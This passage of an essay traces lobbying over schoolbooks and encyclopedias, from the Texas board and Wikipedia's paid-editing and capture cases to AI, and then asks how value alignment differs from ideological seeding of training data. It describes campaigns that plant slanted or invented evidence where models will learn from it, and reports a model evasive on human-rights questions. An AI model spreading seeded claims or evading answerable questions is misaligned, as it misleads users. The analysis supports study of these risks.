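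The public had plenty of chances to speak to the Texas State Board of Education. Conservative groups held a press conference before the April hearing, and Moms for Liberty celebrated the meeting as "a huge victory" (*Texas State Board of Education makes important decisions on K12 social studies*). Nearly 500 people addressed the board in June. On 26 June it adopted the standards for kindergarten to eighth grade and, by 9 votes to 4, a compulsory reading list that includes Bible stories. The board was open about its patriotic purpose, blaming the old approach for producing "generations of students who do not know the greatness of America" (Texas State Board of Education, 2026).

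Criticism did change individual passages. One draft described the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War as a "contribution" to the war effort, and the board replaced the word with "changes". It added Martin Luther King to a list of civil rights leaders. It also restored the expansion of slavery as the central cause of the Civil War after the advisers had removed it, according to The Texas Tribune. A Republican board in a former Confederate state thus rejected the Lost Cause's most important claim a century after the Measuring Rod.

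The board was less willing to listen to objections about Islam. In April it had removed a requirement to teach Muslim contributions to algebra and astronomy. On 4 September it approved high school courses that introduce early Islam through Muhammad's military campaigns, slavery and the capture of women. *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies* (Edison, 2026) reports that Muslim Texans had testified against the passage for days and that at least three of the board's own experts had warned against it. One of them, the philosopher Robert Koons, told the members that most nonreligious scholars consider the source of the claims unreliable. The majority made small changes to the passage and approved it.

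In November 2026, voters gave Democrats an 8 to 7 majority on the board (Hovland, *Democrats Take Majority on Texas State Board of Education*, 2026). It will be their first since 1994 (Teach the Vote, *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards*, 2026). Marisa Pérez-Díaz, a Democratic member, sees an opportunity to reconsider the standards (Davies, *Democratic flip on Texas State Board of Education could bring more inclusive*, 2026). The board has time to do so because schools will not start teaching them until the 2030–31 school year. Elections are a slow way to remove one party's preferences from schoolbooks, and they can just as easily add another party's.

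The board can also decide less contentious questions on their merits. At its last meeting of 2026, it approved two sets of arts materials that the state's education commissioner had not recommended, after music teachers explained why they needed them. Earlier that year, it approved about 4,200 corrections and changes to Bluebonnet Learning, a state-produced curriculum with Bible stories. *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum* (Edison, 2026) mentions copyright concerns, formatting errors and typos among them. Public review evidently missed these problems before the first release.

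### A partisan book that schools declined

In Japan the education ministry checks each textbook, and local boards and private schools choose among the approved ones. In 2001 the ministry approved the *New History Textbook* for junior high schools. Members of the Japanese Society for History Textbook Reform, a nationalist group that thought existing books taught children to be ashamed of their country, wrote the book. The ministry demanded 137 changes before approving it, but critics still objected that it played down Japan's wartime aggression and left out the women whom the Japanese army had forced into brothels. South Korea temporarily recalled its ambassador in protest.

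The society had hoped for 10 per cent of the market and got 0.039 per cent. Only a few private schools and some public schools for children with special needs adopted the book. Teachers' unions and citizens' groups campaigned against it, and one district in Tochigi prefecture reversed its decision to adopt it after protests. The book's authors and purpose were famous by then, so school boards knew what they were choosing. The society also had to persuade hundreds of separate boards, whereas the UDC in North Carolina had needed to persuade only one commission.

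The book failed in the market, but several rival publishers shortened or dropped their own passages on the army's brothels in the same round of textbooks. The society was not solely responsible, since pressure from nationalist politicians had begun years before, but a group may influence the books that schools do buy by making publishers nervous. A later textbook from the same movement reached about 6 per cent of the market after 2015 before falling back to about 1 per cent.

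### Do schoolbooks change what pupils believe?

None of these campaigns included a way to tell what pupils would have believed without them. Two economic studies address this problem by using reforms that reached different places in different years.

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied new textbooks that China introduced in its senior high schools, province by province, between 2004 and 2010. The government had stated which political attitudes it wanted the books to encourage. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared students from the same province who had started high school just before and just after the new books arrived. To account for differences between year groups, they also used students from provinces that had not yet switched.

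Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were modest compared with the usual spread in students' answers. The reform seems to have had little effect on views about the environment and ethnic minorities, which the government had also wanted to change. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. Similarly, in some experiments, fine-tuning changed models' questionnaire answers more reliably than their decisions.

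The students attended one of China's most selective universities, so the results may not apply to everyone, and some students may have given the answers they thought safe. But that caution should affect students who used the old and new books about equally, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The effect also lasted at least some years after the students stopped using the books.

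In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (2024), Arold studied American states that had expanded or cut the coverage of evolution in their science standards. Arold compared neighbouring year groups within the same state, using national school tests to measure their knowledge and a general population survey to measure their beliefs as adults. Going from no coverage to thorough coverage raised the share of pupils who accepted evolution as adults by about 33 percentage points. Pupils also knew more about evolution and were later more likely to work in the life sciences.

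That is a very large effect, but most real reforms moved a state only part of the way, so they would have changed fewer minds. The adult survey was also much smaller than the school tests, which makes its estimate less certain. The lessons changed what people thought about the subject taught, but Arold found no effect on their religiosity or political attitudes. The Chinese books, which dealt directly with politics, did shift political views.

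Both studies examined government changes to the curriculum, and neither tested a lobby's campaign. Still, they make it likely that a group that gets its views into the standards will influence some pupils for years. A single altered paragraph or a free pamphlet probably does much less, because pupils may never read it closely or have to learn it for an exam.

### What held the campaigns back

Exposure worked best against groups that depended on secrecy. NELA's letters and professors were persuasive because they seemed independent, and they lost that advantage once people knew who had paid. But exposing the campaign took an inquiry that could obtain the companies' internal documents, and by then it had been running for years. The Texas grant was easier to discover because it appeared in a public tax filing, but it came to light only after the advisers had done much of their work. In both cases,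 a rule requiring sponsors to identify themselves at the start would have let teachers or board members judge the material before using it.

Public hearings and published objections helped whichever side was better organised. They helped the UDC get Muzzey's textbook dropped, gave the Gablers a platform, and let historians remove some errors from the Texas standards. Critics can speak at a hearing, but board members can still vote as they like. Texas did fix one obvious unfairness when it began to let people speak in favour of a book.

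In Mississippi, a court overturned a state committee's rejection of *Mississippi: Conflict and Change*, a prize-winning history by James Loewen and Charles Sallis. The committee had voted five to two against the book, with the white members opposed and the Black members in favour, and preferred one that ignored lynchings. Loewen and Sallis sued in 1975. The committee's chair told the court that lynchings had happened long ago and asked why anyone should dwell on them. The judge replied, "It's a history book isn't it?" Loewen and Sallis won in 1980, and the state had to approve their book, Facing South reports. The case took five years and depended on a better book already having been written and a legal charity being willing to help.

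Another approach is to bring opposing sides together before anyone writes the book. In 1972, historians and geographers from West Germany and Poland set up a joint textbook commission with the support of their countries' UNESCO committees. Germany had invaded Poland in 1939, and after the war millions of Germans had fled or been expelled from land that became Polish, so each country had events it might want to leave out of its schoolbooks. The commission compared the books and in 1976 published 26 recommendations for teaching the two countries' shared past.

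The recommendations were not binding. Organisations of expelled Germans attacked them, and some conservative-led West German states declined to follow them. The commission's Polish scholars, working under a communist government, could not freely discuss Soviet crimes, so the recommendations omitted the secret agreement of 1939 in which Hitler and Stalin divided Poland, and the Soviet murder of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn. The end of communism removed this constraint. The commission continued, and scholars from both countries went on to produce a four-volume joint history textbook for pupils in both countries, published between 2016 and 2020, more than forty years after the commission first met.

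## How have encyclopedias dealt with editors who serve a cause or a client?

Unlike a textbook board, which decides for one state or district, an encyclopedia has readers everywhere and covers almost every subject that a group might want to slant. The publishers of printed encyclopedias decided in private which complaints to accept. Wikipedia, which volunteers have written since 2001, lets almost anyone edit, so its editors have had to invent rules for people who edit on behalf of a cause or a client.

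### Catholic reviewers at the Encyclopaedia Britannica

In *The Lies And Fallacies Of The Encyclopedia Britanica*, Joseph McCabe accused the Encyclopaedia Britannica's publisher of letting Catholics censor the 14th edition, published in 1929. McCabe was a former Franciscan priest who campaigned against religion, and his pamphlet is hostile, but it quotes two documents that deserve attention.

The Westminster Catholic Federation brought together London's lay Catholic organisations and campaigned on matters such as divorce and birth control, according to Catholic Heritage's *Westminster Catholic Federation*. In an annual report, the Federation said that all 28 volumes of the encyclopedia had been examined, with the "objectionable parts" noted and reasons given for deleting or amending them. On 9 August 1929 it placed a notice in The Times denying "any influence whatever" on the editing. According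 to the notice, the Federation had offered to check statements of fact about the Church, the editor had accepted, and it had then pointed out "certain errors of date and other facts".

We know the wording of both documents only from McCabe's quotations. But McCabe had little reason to invent the notice, since it weakens the accusation, and the Federation was certainly lobbying other publishers in those years. The Free Presbyterian Magazine's *Roman Catholics and School-Books* (1929), a hostile Protestant account, describes the Federation's attempts to change the history books in London's schools. At least two publishers, Blackie and Arnold, refused the Federation.

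The rest of the evidence comes from comparing the 14th edition with earlier ones, which anyone with the volumes can do. The older article on eunuchs called the castrated singers of the Sistine Chapel "the musical glory and the moral shame of the papal choir". The new edition replaced the passage with one sentence, which dated the end of the Italian practice to the accession of Pope Leo XIII and left out the Church's choirs. The older article on Saint Alban said nobody could be certain he had existed, but the new one omitted this and called him "the first martyr of Britain".

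These changes favour the Church, but the editors were shortening articles throughout, and McCabe mostly inferred Catholic involvement from the changes themselves. McCabe suspected it even in an article that treated King Arthur as a real king, while admitting that there was no proof. The evidence supports the claim that Catholics carried out an organised review with the editor's agreement, but it doesn't establish how many changes resulted.

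It was reasonable to ask Catholics to check articles about their Church. Catholics had attacked the 11th edition in a pamphlet called *Poisoning the wells*. *Sailing Under False Colors*, a complaint in the Catholic press, accused encyclopedia publishers of using Catholic scholars' names to attract customers while letting the scholars only suggest changes. The fault was that readers could not see who had reviewed the articles or what the reviewers had asked for. McCabe began investigating only because a correspondent looked up the passage on eunuchs and found it missing.

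### Wikipedia's three defences

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account that made it, so any reader can make that comparison of editions in a few seconds or restore an old version. This public edit history is the first of the site's defences against partisans, but it identifies only an account, usually under a pseudonym, and not the person behind it or whoever is paying that person.

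The second defence is a rule called neutral point of view. An article must present the significant views found in reliable published sources, fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources. It need not give each side equal space, so a group cannot claim half an article just by objecting.

That makes the third defence, the sourcing rules, very important. Anyone who adds a disputed claim has to support it with a reliable source, and volunteers keep a public list of their verdicts on sources that come up often. Partisans therefore fight over the list as well as the articles. In June 2024 editors classed the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organisation, as unreliable on Israel and Zionism. According to JTA, the ADL later pointed out that Wikipedia had since disciplined several editors who took part in the discussion of its reliability.

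Volunteers enforce these rules. Editors choose administrators, who can block accounts and lock pages. On the English-language Wikipedia, an elected Arbitration Committee handles disputes that administrators cannot settle, but it judges editors' conduct rather than who is right about the content. One principle in *Requests for arbitration/Allegations of apartheid/Proposed decision* (2007) is that the committee does not "settle good-faith content disputes among editors". The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that owns the site, generally leaves the articles to the volunteers.

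### What an edit is worth

Experiments give some idea of what a lobby could gain from a Wikipedia article. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, published a random half of them and held back the rest. They looked for the articles' wording in later scientific papers, and estimated that Wikipedia influences roughly one word in 300 in papers on related subjects. Thompson and other colleagues later did the same with about 150 articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions. Judges cited the decisions with published articles over 20 per cent more often than those without.

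In the third experiment, reported in *Wikipedia Matters*, Marit Hinnosaar, Toomas Hinnosaar and colleagues added a few paragraphs and some photographs to articles about randomly chosen Spanish cities in several foreign-language editions. Visitors from countries where those languages are spoken spent about 9 per cent more nights in those cities during the tourist season. Most of the gain came from cities whose articles had been very short. Editors of the Dutch edition deleted nearly all the new text within about a day, although it was accurate and served no client.

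None of these researchers tested slanted text, and they chose quiet subjects where a useful paragraph could survive. A lobby would find it much harder to change a well-watched article on a war than a neglected one on a small company. But chemists and judges are trained to check their sources, and if Wikipedia can influence them, it can probably influence most people. Language models are also trained on Wikipedia, so Compassion Aligned Machine Learning's advice on phrasing text for models also covers Wikipedia edits.

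### Campaigns by volunteers

In April 2008 the pro-Palestinian website Electronic Intifada published emails that it attributed to a group run by the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America (CAMERA), a pro-Israel media monitor. CAMERA was recruiting people to edit Wikipedia so that articles about Israel would be "free of bias and error", in the words of Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2008). Electronic Intifada argued that the emails showed that the organizers wanted to hide the effort from the press, the public and Wikipedia's administrators.

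Most of the individual steps were allowed. Anyone may encourage friends to edit, and the organisers told recruits to act as individuals and discuss policy among themselves. But a private mailing list lets ten people join a discussion and appear to be strangers who agree independently. One experienced editor on the list also suggested that members who wanted to become administrators first avoid the topic of Israel for a while and win other editors' trust. Administrators sanctioned five editors, reasoning that secret coordination was incompatible with an open encyclopedia.

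Writing for a pro-Israel site, Oboler (2008) replied in *Evidence of the secret Palestinian group* that administrators imposed harsh penalties because they believed the threat was new, but that Palestinian advocates had organised in similar ways before. This doesn't excuse CAMERA's secrecy, but it is a fair complaint about enforcement, because Wikipedia relies on leaked emails to detect such groups and so punishes those whose emails leak.

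The Church of Scientology's case a year later didn't depend on a leak, because edits were coming from computers that the Church owned. After what Neowin called the longest arbitration case in Wikipedia's history, the committee voted 10 to 0, with one abstention, to block the Church's internet addresses. Wikipedia had never before blocked all of an organisation's addresses. The committee also penalised individual editors on both sides, since critics of Scientology had behaved badly too. Neowin counted 15 penalised editors, while the Los Angeles Times' *Wikipedia bans Scientology writers* put the number at 40. Chapman (2009) quotes the committee's finding that biographies of living people had suffered the worst damage.

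The committee had blocked internet connections rather than individual Scientologists, and a Scientologist using one of those connections could apply for an exemption by agreeing to follow the site's policies. "They just have to reach out and turn the knob," a volunteer spokesman said in *Wikipedia Blocks Church of Scientology From Editing Entries*. An employee could also edit from home. A Huffington Post writer's claim that the decision was "a threat to our civil liberties", noted in the Digital Media Law Project's *Scientology Suffers Another Setback*, therefore seems overstated. An editor named Durova made a better criticism, reported by The Signpost (2009). Durova said that Wikipedia's penalties are meant to prevent further damage, but the committee was using some of them as punishment.

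### The ruling on Israel and Palestine

The war that began in October 2023 renewed the dispute in which CAMERA had taken part. Editors argued over whether to call Israel's operations in Gaza a genocide and whether to use terms such as "settler colonialism", according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the subject. The Forward explains that administrators often discipline individuals, but that the committee seldom considers banning several people at once. The committee had already heard four cases on the conflict since 2008.

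The Times of Israel reported that the eight editors came from both sides, while JNS, a pro-Israel news service, classed six of them as anti-Israel. The split doesn't show whether the committee was fair, because a fair split would depend on who had broken the rules and how many editors each side had. JNS also cited a report by the media company Pirate Wires that about 40 editors were "hijacking" Wikipedia for the Palestinian cause. People who share an opinion will edit many of the same articles without coordinating, so such overlap is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

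The evidence against a smaller group was better. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the committee banned two editors from the whole site for misconduct off the site. The committee had reviewed a 244-page dossier, published by the same newspaper, on a Wikipedia channel that the group Tech for Palestine ran on the chat service Discord. The accusation against these pro-Palestinian activists was much the same as the one over CAMERA's mailing list 17 years earlier, and outsiders had again found the evidence. Some editors called the committee slow and its decision "toothless".

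The January ruling lets administrators limit an editor to making no more than a third of their edits on the conflict, which hinders people who come to Wikipedia only to fight about it. But the committee still avoids deciding what articles should say. A proposal to let administrators replace emotive words with plainer ones such as "killing" or "attack" failed. Kelly, a Wikipedian who thought the proposal was unworkable because it dictated exact words, told Jewish Journal that the line between conduct and content is already blurred: "the truth is we already do that". Banning the most persistent editors on one side of an argument is bound to affect what the article says.

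Wikipedia's co-founder cannot settle such arguments either. In November 2025, Jimmy Wales argued that the site's article on the Gaza genocide broke its neutrality rule by stating as fact that a genocide was taking place. Many editors disagreed, citing the scholars and United Nations bodies that had reached that conclusion. Wales could join the discussion but not overrule the editors. At OpenAI, by contrast, Sam Altman can overrule anyone about what ChatGPT should value.

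### Editors with clients

Activists often make their sympathies obvious, but paid editors, like the electric companies' professors, are useful to their clients only if they seem impartial.

Wiki-PR, a company in Texas, sold Wikipedia editing to clients on a large scale. By October 2013, volunteers had blocked more than 250 accounts suspected of belonging to a network of paid editors, and had traced many of them to the company. The accounts created flattering articles about businesses and people, citing websites where anyone could publish. A hurried volunteer might see a footnote and assume that the article met Wikipedia's sourcing rule. The editing community banned Wiki-PR, and in November the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent it a letter demanding that it stop.

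The Foundation then changed the site's terms of use. Since June 2014, anyone who receives or expects payment for an edit has had to disclose their employer, client and affiliation on their user page, on the article's discussion page or in the note attached to the edit. The rule doesn't require volunteers for a cause to disclose anything if they neither receive nor expect compensation.

The English edition's conflict-of-interest guideline goes further. It strongly discourages people from directly editing articles about themselves, their employers or their clients, and asks them to propose changes on the discussion page for an independent editor to review. A company can therefore get an honest correction made without editing the article itself, though it may have to wait for a volunteer. This is close to what the Westminster Catholic Federation described in its notice to The Times, except that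 the request and the answer are public.

Honest firms had reason to welcome the rules, because undeclared editing gave their competitors an advantage. In the month the disclosure rule took effect, eleven communications firms publicly promised to comply. Others edited in secret. In August 2015 administrators blocked 381 accounts in a network that had drafted articles about small businesses and then charged the businesses to publish or protect the articles. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a London PR agency had passed Wikipedia work to outside contractors, who edited articles about its clients without declaring the work.

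Outsourcing like this defeats a rule that relies on paid editors to disclose that they are paid. Administrators can compare accounts' technical traces and look for similar habits, but they cannot demand invoices, and Wikipedia forbids editors to publish each other's identities without consent. That ban protects people who write about violent governments, but it also protects the contractor.

### Pressure from Washington

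American politicians have tried to get past that protection. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then acting federal prosecutor for Washington, D.C., wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda and questioning its tax-exempt status. In August, James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry into organised efforts to bias Wikipedia. They asked the Foundation for records on editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined, including information that could help identify them.

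Organised efforts to bias Wikipedia do exist, and an investigator who can demand documents may find evidence that volunteers cannot, as the Federal Trade Commission did with the electric companies. But those companies were spending money in secret, while most Wikipedia editors are private individuals who edit as a hobby. Editors who expect a hostile government to obtain their names may stop writing about that government. The politicians were not neutral about the articles either, so an inquiry into bias could easily have given them influence over the content.

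### An encyclopedia with one owner

Elon Musk, who had long complained that Wikipedia was left-wing, responded by starting a competitor. His AI company, xAI, launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, which its language model, Grok, had written or adapted. Many were close copies of Wikipedia articles, which Wikipedia's free licence permits. Readers could not edit the articles, but they could submit corrections for Grok to accept or reject.

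Only the model can write Grokipedia's articles, so undeclared editors can't slip paragraphs into them. But xAI trains the model, decides how it should weigh sources and controls the review of corrections. Someone who objects to a sentence on Wikipedia can look up who wrote it and argue with the writer in front of other editors, while a complaint on Grokipedia goes back to the system that produced the article.

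Shortly after Grokipedia's launch, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared it with Wikipedia and found that it cited Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times. That is very few citations across hundreds of thousands of articles, but Wikipedia's sourcing rules would normally exclude such a site. In January 2026 The Guardian found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in some of its answers, so one developer's editorial decisions can reach the users of another developer's model.

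Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. David Rozado, in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), found that its articles tended to mention right-leaning public figures in somewhat more negative terms than left-leaning ones. Rules against secret campaigns can't correct a slant that comes from the volunteers' opinions or the sources they trust. But putting a single company in charge replaces that slant with the company's own.

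### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

A few people can take over an encyclopedia that nobody owns. Nationalist administrators ran the Croatian-language Wikipedia for about a decade. Smallbones (2021) describes this in *Croatian Wikipedia*, a Signpost article that draws on the Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021). An outside expert wrote that assessment and remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment.

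The expert found that the administrators had played down the United Nations' war-crimes convictions of Croatians who fought in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. They had relied on biased sources and favoured the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state of the Second World War, and its Ustaše movement. Croatian Wikipedia had the same basic principles as the English edition, but the administrators responsible for enforcing them were breaking them.

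Their leader, who used the name Kubura, also ran a large number of false accounts, known as sockpuppets. On a small site, a group like this can steadily increase its control. Its administrators block critics, other critics give up, and the remaining editors, some of them fictitious, elect more administrators who share the group's views. The English edition has hundreds of administrators and tens of thousands of regular editors, so a group would have to win over or drive out far more people to take control, and its victims could appeal to the Arbitration Committee.

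Croatian editors had no such place to take their complaints, which began in about 2007. Newspapers had covered the problem since 2010, but the only wider forum was a discussion page for all Wikimedia projects, where few participants could read Croatian. A discussion there finally led to a global ban on Kubura in November 2020. The expert called the earlier failures a "significant weakness" in how the Foundation and its volunteers govern the sites. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation had not properly understood the risks.

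Size was one reason for the capture, and the separation of the language editions was another. Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can understand one another, but in 2003 their editions began to split off from a shared Serbo-Croatian one. The report argues that the split let editors sort themselves by political outlook, so Croatian nationalists no longer had to get their wording past Serbs and Bosnians. By contrast, the English articles on Israel and Palestine are unpleasant to work on, but opponents there watch each other's every change. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that articles with politically mixed groups of editors tended to be of higher quality than those with one-sided or moderate groups.

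The public edit history worked best of the three defences. It preserved earlier versions of articles and a record of who changed them, which later editors could use to repair the damage, though it did not prevent the capture. The neutrality and sourcing rules worked only where enough independent people were willing to apply them. The disclosure rule has been the weakest defence because it mainly restrains editors honest enough to obey it.

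To prevent another capture, the report recommended that the Croatian edition choose its administrators jointly with the related editions, and that they consider merging again. A merger would bring back the missing opponents, but it would be hard to accept for people who regard Croatian as a separate language, an objection one reader raised under Smallbones's article. Editors who had left began to return and rewrite the articles, though the report warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names. In March 2026 the edition had 1,106 active users and 14 administrators, according to Wikipedia, so a small, patient group could still influence its content.

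## What separates value alignment from ideological seeding?

Value alignment means training a model to act on values its developer has chosen, such as honesty. Ideological seeding means placing value-laden data where models will learn from it, to advance a contested cause without the knowledge or agreement of the people affected, as the Pravda network does. A developer that quietly trained its model to favour one political party would be doing both.

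Every training set favours something, so the presence of values can't be what separates alignment from ideological seeding. Teachers face the same difficulty. In the Blog of the APA's *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), the philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel asks what a primary school teacher could safely put on the classroom walls. "In God We Trust" favours believers, and a national flag favours a nation. A teacher in Idaho received a reprimand for a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" and showed hands of different skin colours. Pavel thinks bare walls would also shape the children, but differently. Deleting a subject from training data shapes a model too. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a model's training text, the model made fewer harmful choices.

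### Philosophers on indoctrination

In the early twentieth century, American educators used "education" and "indoctrination" as synonyms. "Indoctrination" became a term of criticism when John Dewey and other reformers objected to implanting ideas in children, according to *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (Lang, 2007). Philosophers have since tried to define indoctrination by the content of the teaching, its method, the teacher's intention or the outcome for the pupil.

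A language model is more like a teacher whose education someone else controlled than like a pupil. One-sided training may lead it to mislead its users, but there is no good evidence that such training wrongs the model itself.

On the content view, teaching becomes indoctrination when it promotes an ideology. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, points out that liberal democracy is an ideology too, so ordinary civics lessons would count as indoctrination. Exempting true ideologies doesn't help much. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare objected that such an exemption assumes there is a right doctrine and that the teacher knows it. A developer filtering ideology out of its data would have to make the same assumption. The philosopher Thomas Green held that people can also be indoctrinated with truths, which they then believe without knowing that they are true. Someone who accepts a chatbot's correct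 answer without any reasons is in much the same position.

The method view defines indoctrination as teaching that bypasses the pupil's reason, for instance by punishing questions or hiding evidence. Next-token training always bypasses the model's reason, because it adjusts the weights towards the text however weak the argument is, so even teaching a model arithmetic would be indoctrination by this standard. The test is more useful for the model's answers, since a chatbot that omits the evidence against its position bypasses the user's reason. But Ranalli notes that indoctrinators often give reasons and may also drill their pupils in rebuttals. CaML's documents also contain many reasons and figures, and many of these are invented.

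In the best-known definition based on intention, Ivan Snook says that to indoctrinate is to teach "with the intention that the pupil or pupils believe p regardless of the evidence". Burtt (2007) offers counterexamples in both directions in *Intention Is Not Enough*. A devout teacher may sincerely think that all the evidence supports her faith, yet leave her pupils unable to consider anything else. An incompetent teacher may try to indoctrinate and fail. Both cases have parallels in AI. Chinese state media seem to have influenced AI models without meaning to, while the Pravda network probably does mean to but had little success in one audit on subjects that other media covered well.

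Intentions are hard to prove, but CaML published unusually good evidence of its own intentions. It requested "realistic statistics" in its template without supplying any, which comes close to wanting a model to believe something regardless of the evidence.

The outcome view, which Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena defend, is the most promising for models. Dahlbeck (2021) quotes their definition of closed-minded belief in *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*. A person is closed-minded about a belief when excessive emotional attachment to it makes them unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons against it. A model can behave this way without having emotions. A tester could give the model good evidence against a planted value and see whether it weighs or dismisses that evidence. The tester could then check how open-minded users are after talking to the model.

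This test works for any value. Ranalli's *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* argues that people can be indoctrinated into liberal democratic beliefs just as they can into fascist ones. Ranalli looks for teaching that makes it reprehensible even to consider the alternatives, and a developer could search a dataset for that. Judging by outcomes has to wait until after training, when an open-weight model may already be in circulation.

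All these views focus on one teacher and one pupil. Rebecca Taylor's *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) instead treats indoctrination as the work of a system of people with authority. John White replied that the blame belongs mainly with policymakers, and that a teacher may be as much a victim of the system as the pupils. White's version suits language models better because the model only passes on what it has learned, so the responsibility lies with the people who supply the data, train on it and republish the results.

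### Five questions

Lang quotes two philosophers, Luise and David McCarty, who doubt that the word "indoctrination" has a hidden essence. They call indoctrination an abstract line and add that "if we do not draw it, nothing gets drawn". The history of schoolbooks and encyclopedias gives some guidance on where to draw the line for training data, because it shows what people needed to know to object in time.

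One test is whether the source of the values is declared. Teachers could not judge the electric companies' pamphlets properly until they knew who had paid for them. But openness alone is not enough, since the United Daughters of the Confederacy published its demands and still got a false history into Southern schools.

One test is whether the evidence in the data is true. People who disagree about everything else can often agree on this. The Texas board fined publishers for factual errors that the Gablers had found, and even the couple's opponents could accept that the errors were real.

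One test is whether the value is widely shared or contested. West Germany and Poland needed a joint commission for their history books, but they probably would not have needed one for arithmetic books. A value counts as contested only if the dispute is reasonable. Ranalli warns that a serious classroom debate about whether the Holocaust happened would mislead pupils into thinking that informed people are divided over it. The answer also depends on who is asked. The Lost Cause could look uncontested in the South because the people with the most reason to contest it could not vote.

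One test is whether the model's developer agreed. The editor of the Encyclopaedia Britannica accepted the Catholic reviewers' help, whereas nobody at Wikipedia had accepted Wiki-PR's. A developer that knows about an offer of data can inspect it and refuse. But a developer cannot consent for its users, just as Britannica's readers learned nothing from the editor's consent.

One question is whether users can see the value and change it. Wikipedia's edit history let later editors repair the damage on the Croatian site. Values in a model are much harder to spot. Brazilek and Tidmarsh mention that Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, seemed to be genuinely motivated by animal welfare and that nobody noticed for months. *Another Look at Indoctrination* criticizes philosophers for debating method, content and intention while neglecting the learner's experience. Asking what users can see and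 change is meant to avoid that mistake.

Inventing evidence is wrong whatever the value, but the other requirements matter more when the value is contested, so the answers should not simply be added up. For example, many users would feel wronged if a developer had secretly trained its model to oppose immigration, but few would if it forgot to announce that it had trained the model to discourage suicide.

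### Five cases

The cases below include CaML's documents, the Pravda network, Clock Tower X and a developer's published constitution. A constitution, such as the one Anthropic uses for Claude, is a list of principles that a developer trains its model to follow.

The fifth is a model that its maker openly labels as partisan. *comrade-ai-2 LoRA (Mistral-7B-Instruct)* (Firestone, 2025) is a version of a small French open-weight model that answers questions from a "Marxist–Leninist anti-revisionist perspective". Lezlee Firestone wrote roughly 500 questions and answers for it by hand. The result is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load on top of the unchanged original model.

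| Case | Declared source? | True evidence? | Shared or contested value? | Developer's agreement? | Can users see and change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaML's documents | Yes, in its paper and on Hugging Face | No, it includes invented studies and figures | Shared at its core, contested in many applications | Not needed for CaML's own copy of Llama; a lab would have to accept the data | Yes, if they read the model's page and can retrain it |
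| Pravda network | No | Often not | Contested | No | Hardly, since chatbots seldom identify the sites |
| Clock Tower X | Yes, on its websites and in US filings | Not established | Contested | No | Only if a chatbot links to the page and they find the label |
| Published constitution | Yes | Depends on the texts used to teach it | Mostly shared, partly contested | Yes | They can read it and change some behaviour with instructions |
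| comrade-ai-2 | Yes, with a named author | Unchecked | Contested | Not needed beyond the licence | Yes, they can remove the adapter |

The Pravda network meets every criterion for seeding. Clock Tower X has disclosed its client to the government and to website visitors, but most of the people it may influence through chatbots see neither disclosure. For them, the effect is close to seeding, even though the firm has followed the disclosure rules.

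CaML's main fault is the invented evidence, which it could correct by using real studies. The stories in its competition aren't presented as studies, but the organisers told writers not to mention the project's purpose in their texts.

A published constitution is the clearest case of alignment, but publishing principles doesn't make them uncontroversial or tell users exactly how the model will behave. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It gave several viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 per cent of the time. The researchers thought it should simply have answered, and suggested that Anthropic's constitution and character training were the likely cause. Many people who approve of a principle such as avoiding harm would not expect it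 to make a model evasive about human rights.

Comrade-ai-2 is one-sided by design, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Marxism is one of Ranalli's examples of an ideology, and the training answers include rebuttals of liberal and anarchist arguments, so a teacher who used them on a class might well be indoctrinating it. But someone who installs a model with this name and description has asked for Marxist answers. The theories of indoctrination were made for pupils who can't leave the class, and they are too strict for adults who knowingly choose such a model. The description calls the training data private but also says it is included for review. This probably misled few people, since the page showed 11 downloads in a month.

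Other labelled models cover other parts of the political spectrum. bluejwu discloses that *conservative-gpt2* was trained on articles from Fox, The American Conservative and The Washington Times. Rozado made LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* to show that moderate computing power is enough to move a model to a chosen political position. Users can learn about a model's slant from a label, but not which of its claims are false. In a sample on the conservative model's page, Donald Trump promises to pardon "then-President Barack Obama". GPT-2, the old model it was built on, would probably invent such things after training on any newspaper.

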